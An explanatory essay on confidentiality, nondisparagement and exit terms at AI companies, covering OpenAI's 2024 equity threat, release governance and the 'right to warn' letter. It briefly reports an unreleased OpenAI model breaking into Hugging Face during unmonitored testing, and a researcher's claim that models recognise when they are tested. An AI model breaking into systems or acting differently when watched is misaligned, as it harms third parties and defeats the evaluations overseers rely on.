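# Confidentiality terms that limit what AI company staff and outside evaluators can disclose

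## Who checks AI models, and what a confidentiality term does

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier companies, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They check, for example, whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. The testers usually work under contracts that limit what they may disclose about what they learn. These limits cause no trouble most of the time, but they matter when a tester concludes that a model is too dangerous and the company releases it anyway, because the contract then helps determine whether anyone else learns of the disagreement.

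Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework of rules for such decisions in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

A *checker* is anyone whose task includes judging whether a model is safe to build, use or release. Some are current or former company staff, and others work for outside organizations.

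Current employees see the most, because they can test a model while it is still in training, read the internal results and argue with the people who built it. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a group called Preparedness assesses catastrophic risks, and accounts of how it now works conflict. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided up its work. OpenAI denied this and said the people leading the work all report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks. This puts the analysis closer to the engineers, as The Next Web acknowledges, but it also means that the first person to hear a warning may be a manager responsible for releasing a product.

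Former employees lose their access but keep what they know, and some of their duties to the company continue. Several signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter, in which current and former AI company staff asked for more freedom to raise concerns. According to AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, one signatory, Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, now runs the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. Two others, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, moved from OpenAI to its competitor Anthropic. Someone who moves between AI companies can therefore owe confidentiality to both.

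Outside evaluators do not work for the AI companies whose models they test. The best-known example is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access that they provide. A company cannot dismiss an outside evaluator, but it can stop offering pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before the public can use it.

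### How a company decides on a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests and compile the results into a report. A panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and judges whether the model has reached a danger threshold. In biology and chemistry, for instance, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training make a known threat. For a model at that level, a second report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. The panel can then recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards.

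The panel's recommendation goes to the chief executive, or to someone the chief executive names, who makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI says the panel cannot "filibuster," meaning that the leadership can decide without waiting for its advice. The leadership also appoints the panel's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair.

Anthropic divides the work in much the same way. Under the 2026 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff experts draft a Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its assessment is adequate and what should happen to the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the board. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that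 other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

There are decent reasons to keep checkers in an advisory role. Test results rarely settle whether to release a model, and somebody has to weigh them against the benefits of release and take responsibility for the outcome. A checker with a veto could also block every release. But if checkers only advise, a company can follow all its own rules and still release a model that its checker thinks is unsafe. The checker is then *overruled*, meaning that the decision-makers heard the warning and did not follow it.

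The people who make decisions about AI models sometimes misjudge them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that during testing an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. By that account, OpenAI failed to foresee the risk rather than dismissing a warning.

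OpenAI announced in the same month, August 2026, that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the procedure above may change. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, still referred readers to the Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. The company can reject a checker's objections at any of these stages, and before release the public may not know that the model exists.

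### Why companies ask for secrecy

A company has ordinary reasons for confidentiality, such as keeping competitors from getting for free a training method it spent heavily to develop. Information counts as a *trade secret* only if it has value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, so a company that showed such information to testers without a contract might lose trade secret protection. Even with outside reviewers who see nearly everything, Anthropic may withhold an item if sharing it would endanger the company's legal right to treat it as confidential.

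Security and preventing misuse are also reasons for confidentiality. Details of how a company stores and guards its models would help a thief, and a report that explained exactly how a model had helped with a pathogen could serve as instructions.

Evaluators share these worries and also want to keep their own access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

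A single finding can contain both information that should stay secret and information that other people need. For example, if a model can coach a beginner through a dangerous procedure, others should be warned that it can, but publishing the procedure itself would be hazardous. A broad confidentiality term covers both, while a carefully drafted one covers only the procedure.

### The terms

A *nondisclosure agreement* (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing information it defines as confidential. Employees usually accept one when they join, and evaluators usually accept one before they get access to a model ahead of its release. A *nondisparagement clause* forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based only on public information.

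Suppose a former employee says at a conference, "The company's published test results show that it released this model too early." A nondisparagement clause would forbid this criticism, but an NDA would not, because the results are already public. Making the same criticism by describing unpublished results would violate both.

In a *general release*, a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, which can include a claim over how the job ended. Companies often offer money in exchange. *Vested equity* is a share in the company's value that the employee has already earned. Employees usually keep it whatever happens later, which is why OpenAI's exit agreements, which threatened it, caused an outcry in 2024.

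Evaluators more often face *publication review*, a company's right to read, and sometimes approve, what they want to publish. The review may lead to *redaction*, the removal of a passage at the company's request.

Two contracts with the same title can differ a great deal in how tightly they bind a checker. Five questions bring out the difference:

1. What information does the term cover? It may list particular items, such as a model's size and cost, or take in everything the signer learns at work, including the fact that a test took place.
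2. Who may be told? Some terms make exceptions for a lawyer, a regulator or the company's own board.
3. How long does it last? A duty to keep quiet about a model might end on the day of its release, or never.
4. What does a breach cost? An employee may lose a job, a former employee may face a lawsuit or lose equity, and an evaluator may get no access to the next model.
5. Is the term itself secret? If it is, outsiders may take a signer's silence for approval. Anthropic has promised that any nondisparagement clause it offers will leave the signer free to reveal that the clause exists, and free to raise safety concerns.

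### One finding, taken as far as it will go

In a hypothetical case, a tester on an AI company's staff discovers that an unreleased model can guide a person with basic laboratory training through work that used to need an expert, and she reports it. The company's safety panel accepts the finding but judges that its filters, which block dangerous requests, reduce the risk enough. She has seen the filters fail and says so. The chief executive sides with the panel, and the company releases the model.

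Taking her concern beyond the people who rejected it is called *escalation*. The steps, in order, are management, the safety committee or board, a regulator, an outside expert, and finally the press and the public. The case is invented, but the rules she would face come from real companies.

She starts with management, where an NDA hardly matters because everyone she speaks to works for the company. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* asks staff in her position to consider whether the decision involved good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is fair, and it may be true in her case, since the panel could know more about the filters than she does.

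OpenAI also promises to protect anyone who raises a concern in good faith from retaliation, and says staff have had an anonymous hotline, the "Integrity Line", since April 2024. Anonymity will not help an employee much if she alone ran the test she is reporting on. AIWI also warns that an internal policy gives staff enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not cancel them. The group cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably report internally first, so the figure does not show that going outside is safer, but it does show that reporting internally does not guarantee protection.

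When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, it gave the committee authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board can also reverse a decision. But the company's leaders brief the committee, so unless the tester approaches its members herself, they will hear about her objection only from the people who overruled her, if they hear about it at all.

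Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its scaling policy to more than one recipient, and the board gets a quarterly update on the reports. AIWI reviewed the version of this channel that Anthropic published in December 2025 and pointed out that it covers only breaches of that policy and is not a complete whistleblowing system. Evaluation organizations seem to be able to use it too. According to Anthropic (2026), a March update added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries. The tester would still have the same difficulty, because she thinks the decision was wrong, and the policy leaves that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they followed the procedure, she has no breach to report.

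OpenAI confirms that its staff may go to government agencies and names four: the National Labor Relations Board, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. The first three deal with labor relations, job discrimination and financial markets. A finding about pathogens would concern them only if it also involved some other wrong, such as a misleading statement to investors.

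She might do better to ask an outside expert, such as a university virologist, whether the result is as serious as she thinks. This is the most modest thing she could ask for, and often the hardest to get. The law protects many reports to regulators, but an NDA with no exception for experts restricts a private talk with a scientist much as it restricts a newspaper interview. Companies can bring in experts themselves. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may" do so, and since April 2026 Anthropic's trust has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In both cases, the tester doesn't choose the expert or decide what the expert sees.

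That leaves the press and the public. *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections*, a summary of the "right to warn" letter, lists an end to retaliation against people who go public among the letter's requests. Without a promise not to retaliate, the tester breaks her NDA if she publishes the result. The NDA does not apply if she discusses only what the company has already published, but a nondisparagement clause would. Without that clause, she can say that she opposed the release, but she cannot give the evidence. The company can respond with whichever test results it chooses to publish.

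## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars. On 17 May, Piper (2024) revealed in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the agreement lasted for life and barred signers from acknowledging it existed. Vox published the documents five days later. By 23 May, OpenAI had dropped the ban on criticism and released most signers from it.

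### Equity that came with a condition

OpenAI is a private company, so its staff cannot sell their stakes on a stock exchange. In 2024 they held "units," which entitled them to a share of the company's profits. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for these units. An employee earned a quarter of the units after one year and the rest in monthly installments over the next three years.

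Anyone who left OpenAI had 60 days to sign a general release. If they missed the deadline, OpenAI could treat all their units, including vested ones, as canceled from the day they left, and they had to return any money the units had paid out since. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company," so OpenAI decided what went into it. The provision did not mention criticism. A new employee who read it carefully would have expected to give up the right to sue over the job and probably nothing more.

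The same agreement gave OpenAI other ways to affect a former employee's units:

| Power | When OpenAI could use it | Effect on vested units |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for not signing | The leaver had not signed a release after 60 days | Reduced to zero |
| Cancellation after removal | OpenAI removed the holder on certain grounds, such as harm to its interests | Reduced to zero |
| Forced buyout | At any time after the employee left | OpenAI paid fair market value |
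| Control over share sales | Whenever OpenAI organized or approved a sale | The holder kept the units but might not be able to sell them |

The second power, as worded, was narrower than Vox's description of it as applying to anyone the company dismissed. Losing the job was not enough by itself, but one of the grounds was a good-faith judgment by OpenAI that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. The company could plausibly have made that judgment about a prominent public critic.

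OpenAI's power to exclude people from share sales could in practice do almost as much damage as cancelling their equity. Holders of a private company's shares can usually sell only in a *tender offer*, a sale that the company organizes, and these can be years apart. Someone whom OpenAI never invited to sell could own units worth millions of dollars on paper and have no way to turn them into cash.

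### What the exit papers contained

The papers OpenAI (2024) gave one departing employee start with a letter confirming the resignation. Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel, signed the letter. According to the letter, an employee with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units."

By signing the release, the employee gave up every claim against OpenAI up to that date, including whistleblowing claims under federal or state law, as far as the law allows people to waive them. In return, the employee kept the units that had already vested and got nothing else.

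The nondisparagement clause that followed barred "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, if the speaker made them in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation." It had no end date and made no exception for statements that were true or relied only on public information. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors and investors. Few people would want to risk their savings on the argument that a measured criticism was not calculated to harm anyone's reputation.

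Departing employees had to keep the exit agreement's terms confidential "now and forever" and could discuss them only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family. If a spouse mentioned the terms to a friend, the former employee had breached the agreement. Current employees therefore had little chance of learning what terms they would face when they left.

A separate confidentiality clause covered the company's policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies" as well as its trade secrets. Disclosing any of these required written consent from the chief operating officer. A former safety researcher could therefore have broken the agreement by saying how many people had left the safety team, even without criticizing the company. The confidentiality agreement that employees had signed when they joined also stayed in force.

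Departing employees could still file charges with state and federal agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations, but they gave up any money that might result. They also kept labor rights that the law does not let people waive.

If someone broke the agreement, OpenAI could seek damages and a court order, take back the equity, and recover its legal costs if it won. The agreement set no limit on damages, so that person could in principle have owed more than the equity was worth. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco.

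The papers also set a much shorter deadline than the equity agreement did. The release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days.

### How OpenAI got signatures

Vox found two cases in which OpenAI's exit papers expired after a week. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity," adding that this was true for everyone and that the company was "doing things by the book."

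Most people gave in, according to Vox, but one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers that replaced the warning that it could cancel his units with a threat to exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed. The company may have judged this threat easier to defend, since the equity agreement let it choose who could sell.

When Vox asked about this tactic, OpenAI answered that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. That may be true, but price was only part of the issue. OpenAI had held three share sales by then, the first in mid-2021 and the latest ending in March 2024. CNBC (2024) learned from an internal document that former employees typically got to sell months after current staff. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier rules also penalized people who had joined a competitor.

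### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal, and what a threat costs

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. He wrote that he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can). He refused to sign the exit agreement.

Kokotajlo explained why he was giving up his equity on the online forum LessWrong, where a user called simeon_c had proposed raising money to reward him. He estimated that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to be able to criticize OpenAI later, but did not yet know what he would want to say and was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it. He added that he was still not completely free to speak, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

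The encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he got to keep it, but he had no way to know he would when he refused to sign the exit agreement.

The same sum shows why OpenAI did not need to carry out its threat for the threat to work. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested units and thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will cancel them over a critical article. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the amount:

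0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000

Even at a probability of 1%, the expected loss would be $20,000. The writer would bear all of this loss, while most of the benefit would go to others, such as the public, regulators and colleagues still at the company. Someone who cared a good deal about AI safety could reasonably decide to keep quiet.

This calculation probably understates the pressure, because losing most of what you own is worse than losing the same amount from a large fortune. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. If $2 million is 85% of a family's wealth, the family has about $2.35 million in total and would keep 15% of it after a cancellation. Under logarithmic utility, a 10% risk of that outcome is as bad as a certain loss of the fraction

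1 − 0.15^0.10 ≈ 0.17

of the family's wealth. That is about $400,000, or twice the simple expected loss.

Some people who signed exit agreements did not take the threat to their equity seriously. Beth Barnes, who led research at METR in 2024, had signed an earlier OpenAI exit agreement. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, she recalled that she had almost certainly never thought about OpenAI taking back equity. She had already sold all of hers to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. People leaving in 2024 had more reason to worry, because OpenAI representatives were warning them about their equity by email.

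### What Altman said he knew

On 18 May, the day after the first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized on social media. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling equity, but wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

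No evidence has emerged that OpenAI ever canceled a former employee's vested units, including those of the few who refused to sign. That does not show whether the threat kept others from speaking, because a company has no reason to cancel the units of people who sign and stay quiet.

Altman's claim that he did not know is harder to assess. On 10 April 2023 he signed the Aestas agreement, which allowed OpenAI to cancel the units of anyone who did not sign a release and to decide who could take part in share sales. Vox pointed out that all three signatures on it were his. The agreement is more than fifty pages long, and a chief executive might sign such a document on his lawyers' advice without reading every clause. Its release provision also did not mention criticism, so Altman could have known about the release but not the nondisparagement clause. Still, as the person who signed for the company,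 he was responsible for knowing that it could cancel vested equity.

Kwon could less easily claim ignorance, because the letter he signed stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. In a message to staff that Vox obtained, he wrote that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the long delay in catching it was his fault. That would mean his team noticed it around April 2024, about when Kokotajlo left. OpenAI did not answer directly when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the equity agreement without Altman's knowledge.

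### The release of 23 May 2024

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also said it would remove the nondisparagement language from its exit papers and release former staff from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual."

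In a mutual agreement, OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the former employee. OpenAI could have released these people from their promise and still kept its own, though it is understandable that the company treated their cases separately, because both sides had negotiated for something and a former employee might want to keep OpenAI's promise. The people most able to negotiate a mutual agreement were probably senior, and therefore likely to know the most about how the company makes decisions.

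OpenAI's release emails did not all lift the same restrictions. One person who had worked there in 2017, before the company offered equity, was released only from the nondisparagement clause and a ban on recruiting OpenAI staff. The requirement to keep the agreement secret apparently still applied, and the person was unsure whether they could even mention the release. They asked human resources for permission, then described the experience in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. OpenAI told people who had left later that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all.

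Barnes raised a legal problem with these emails. The parties could change the exit agreement only in a document they both signed, so an email from one side might not have been enough. The phrase "does not intend to enforce" also describes the company's plans, which can change. In practice, OpenAI would have had great trouble suing someone after publicly announcing that it would not.

The promise of 23 May did not cover share sales, and Vox criticized OpenAI for not committing to let people take part in them even if they refused to sign or criticized the company. OpenAI partly addressed this the next month by changing its policy so that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). However, OpenAI made this change itself, and a company policy is easier to change than a contract.

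### Would the clause have held up?

The strongest legal objection to the release is that OpenAI gave departing employees only units they had already earned in return for signing. A contract normally requires each side to give something it does not already owe. OpenAI could have replied that the units had never been unconditional, since the equity agreement had always required a release.

That reply works for the release of claims but less well for the other terms. Employees had agreed in advance to sign away legal claims, but not to promise never to criticize the company or mention the agreement. OpenAI had the right to settle the form and substance of the release, and its lawyers might have argued that this covered the extra terms. But a promise to keep quiet is not a release of claims, and a judge could well have seen the added clauses as a surprise that employees had a week to accept.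 The papers also had employees state that they were signing without duress, which would have helped OpenAI somewhat.

Other provisions favored the company. If a court struck out one clause, the others would survive, so a former employee could defeat the nondisparagement clause and still be bound by confidentiality. The loser in arbitration generally had to pay the winner's legal fees, so even a former employee with the better legal argument would have needed money and a willingness to take a risk.

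Barnes understood from legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially under a strict reading of the nondisparagement clause. She also thought that suing someone over a reasonable safety criticism would be completely against OpenAI's interests. That seems right, because lawsuits attract publicity. Her reasoning is less reassuring about share sales, because OpenAI could have excluded a critic from them without going to court, leaving the critic to start any legal action.

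OpenAI withdrew the clause before any public ruling settled these questions. Whistleblowers later complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements, but the regulator considers a different legal question.

### Who had signed

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed more than 500 former staff who might have signed the clause. At first, only five had publicly reported being released from it. Several of the others held jobs assessing AI models or advising governments on them, including senior roles at the UK and US AI safety institutes.

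The post proposed a remedy based on the *warrant canary*. Some internet companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret government demand for user data, and remove the statement if they receive one. Former OpenAI employees who were free to speak could likewise say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative.

The responses showed that outsiders can infer little from silence. Three people in safety and policy jobs who were first listed in the post as possible signers replied that they had never signed, and their names were removed. One commenter doubted that the clause had much effect on people in government or evaluation roles, who already avoid attacking individual companies so as not to seem biased. That may be true of their everyday work, but an official who judges a company's model should not have a secret financial reason to avoid offending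 that company, even if the official would have stayed neutral anyway.

People also disagreed about how much the agreement prohibited. The post's first interpretation was that a clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships ruled out anything that might reduce the company's value, which could have included supporting regulation. Jacob Hilton, one of the former employees who signed the "right to warn" letter, argued that the clause was meant only to stop people from poaching OpenAI's clients and partners. Hilton's interpretation fits the wording better, because the clause lists employees, suppliers, vendors and investors but does not mention regulators.

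### What other companies did

OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity appears to have been unusual. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual." A former OpenAI employee who commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* described their clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company, as "way more normal." It barred them from recruiting Alphabet's staff for a limited time.

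In mid-2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had also used nondisparagement terms, routinely including them in severance agreements, which offer departing staff extra money, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never linked the terms to vested equity, was removing them from its standard agreements, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic also acknowledged that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could reveal them.

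Refusing OpenAI's terms put already earned pay at risk, not just an offer of severance as at Anthropic. But Anthropic's terms could still mislead outsiders while signers believed they had to keep the terms secret. Anthropic later promised to let signers disclose such a clause and raise safety concerns, but a former employee might still have to decide whether a complaint, such as one about a rushed product launch or misleading marketing, counts as a safety concern.

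OpenAI's standard exit papers should no longer include a nondisparagement clause, but departing staff are still bound by the confidentiality terms they agreed to when they joined. In its May 2024 statement, OpenAI did not promise to stop asking departing staff for a general release of claims.

### What leavers have said since

Some former OpenAI staff criticized the company before the clause was removed. Jan Leike had helped lead the team responsible for keeping future, more capable AI under control. On the day of Piper's first article, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products," Business Insider reported. In June 2024, Kokotajlo signed the "right to warn" letter and told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first there." Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed his remark.

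As the title of that article suggests, the critics offered their conclusions but little of the evidence, most of which their confidentiality agreements still covered. Barnes thought confidentiality had always been the stronger restraint, because it applies to any criticism based on what a person saw at work. Barnes also described informal pressures, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate on research or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues. Changing a contract would not remove these pressures, nor would it change many researchers' preference for acting as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

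Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years and publicly criticized its use of copyrighted material. Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October after running into limits on what he could publish. Fortune (2024) noted that others had faced similar problems over research.

By 2026, former employees could criticize OpenAI's finances while still holding its shares. That July, Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) profiled a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 in equity that he called overvalued and could not sell. Under the 2024 agreement, that criticism might have cost him the equity. He still depended on the company for a chance to sell it.

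Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. His post announcing it had over 115 million views by the time Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He left after four months, two months before any of his equity would vest, so he gave up a future reward, whereas Kokotajlo had risked pay he had already earned. Axios contrasted Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

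Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his public concerns included unsafe development practices, and he spoke about AI companies in general. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, a warning like that could have put his OpenAI equity at risk.

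Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about what pressure to race would lead it to do later. He told Axios that models now know when someone is testing them and that this had become a daily part of working with them. He did not give Axios an unpublished test result or name a release decision that he thought was wrong. It is unclear from the interview whether he had no such evidence or was keeping to his confidentiality agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

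By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The 2024 exit agreement would have barred a former employee from publicly calling OpenAI "broken." But someone who wrote the safety reports would also know which findings the company had left out, and those would remain confidential.

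## The "right to warn" letter and how companies answered it

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement, helped organize the letter.

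Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the foundational research for modern AI, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

### Why the signers wanted new promises

AI companies know things about their models that outsiders do not, such as what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. The signers argued that companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, no duty to share it with the public, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They said that until governments could check for themselves, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company, which might be failing to address them.

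The signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did not solve this problem because it focuses on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated. Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, gave an example in a statement reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI had promised careful testing in its Preparedness Framework, but the team doing the testing might not have enough time to finish. Breaking a voluntary promise is not a crime, so the team could complain only to OpenAI.

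The argument is strongest for models a company has not released. Once a model is public, academics and journalists can test it too, but they still cannot see the company's internal results or learn who objected to the release.

### The four principles

The signers asked companies to commit to four principles. These would be voluntary promises, so a company could also withdraw them.

The letter's signatories wanted companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and to stop punishing such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit." "Hindering" is broader than "canceling" and would plausibly cover excluding a critic from share sales, which OpenAI had threatened to do to a former employee who hired a lawyer. This promise would let people criticize a company in the press, but only using public information, because their confidentiality agreements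 would still apply.

The signers also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" channel through which current and former staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. NDAs often prevent staff from taking concerns to outside experts. The signers did not explain "verifiably," but they presumably chose the word because people who distrust their employer need more than its assurance that nobody can trace a report.

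The letter's third request was for a culture of open criticism. Staff could raise risk-related concerns under their own names with the same recipients and with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. That exception covers much less than the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's 2024 exit papers. Under the letter's terms, a former employee could probably have told a reporter how many people had left the safety team, since a headcount is rarely a trade secret.

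Finally, companies would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly shared risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed." Only this promise would let an evaluator show unpublished evidence to the press. The signers said people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, should use it first. Until then, people should remain free to go to the public.

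A company could therefore protect its secrets by setting up the channel. The channel had to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization, so a hotline to the company's own legal department would not be enough. According to Zvi, two of the signers, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, said the aim was to get companies to create such a channel. Companies would have little reason to create one if they faced no consequence for not doing so.

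### Objections and replies

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, publicly told the signers they were making a serious mistake. He supported some form of whistleblower protection, but thought the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgment. Some of that information could be dangerous in itself. He preferred a narrower promise that protected discussion of risk that didn't reveal confidential material.

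His worry about judgment has some basis, because the signers never defined "risk-related," and their examples ranged from entrenched inequality to human extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind engineer who told a British employment tribunal that Google had unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google denies that it fired him for his opinions. People could disagree about whether a protest like his is a "risk-related" warning or a political statement.

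The lack of a definition does little harm inside a company, where an off-topic report wastes a few hours. OpenAI's current policy, for example, covers any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Publishing confidential information is riskier and seems to need a narrower definition, or someone independent to decide what a broad one covers.

Achiam's narrower promise would protect most public commentary on AI risk, but it would not help the tester in the earlier hypothetical case, who saw a model's filters fail and whose only evidence is an unpublished result. An independent body that could receive the result in confidence would help her without making it public. Zvi similarly preferred a regulator that could take such information privately. AIWI already runs a limited service of this kind, Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously question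 independent experts. Their questions cannot reveal confidential information, so an expert can discuss the type of problem but not the actual test result.

Achiam also feared that if safety researchers claimed a right to disclose confidential information, product teams would trust them less and stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. He argued that staff had long been free to talk publicly about catastrophic risk as long as they kept secrets. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She replied that colleagues had sought out her ethical concerns about product launches, even though they knew she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that people who raise objections internally can keep being invited to meetings, but it does not show that colleagues would be as welcoming to someone who might later take the discussion to a newspaper.

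The signers' conditions were meant to make such disclosures rare, and most whistleblowers seem to behave as the conditions require. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, reported that almost all of them had tried informal complaints and then an official channel before approaching the media. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the whistleblower had first reported internally in 75% of successful cases at the US securities regulator.

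An internal channel for raising concerns may also fail in practice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said he had received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security after a major incident. OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was a leak, but he said the company told him he would have received only a warning for that if he had not sent the memo. This is only his side, and OpenAI had not publicly responded when Zvi wrote about it. If Aschenbrenner is right, an OpenAI employee could not safely take even a security problem to the board.

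The signers said little about what counts as failure. A channel that never replies has clearly failed, but the hypothetical tester got a reply. The safety panel accepted her finding, and the chief executive decided to release the model anyway. The company would say its process had worked, while she would say it had failed because the model was still unsafe. The letter does not resolve this disagreement, so an overruled tester could not know in advance whether the promise covered her.

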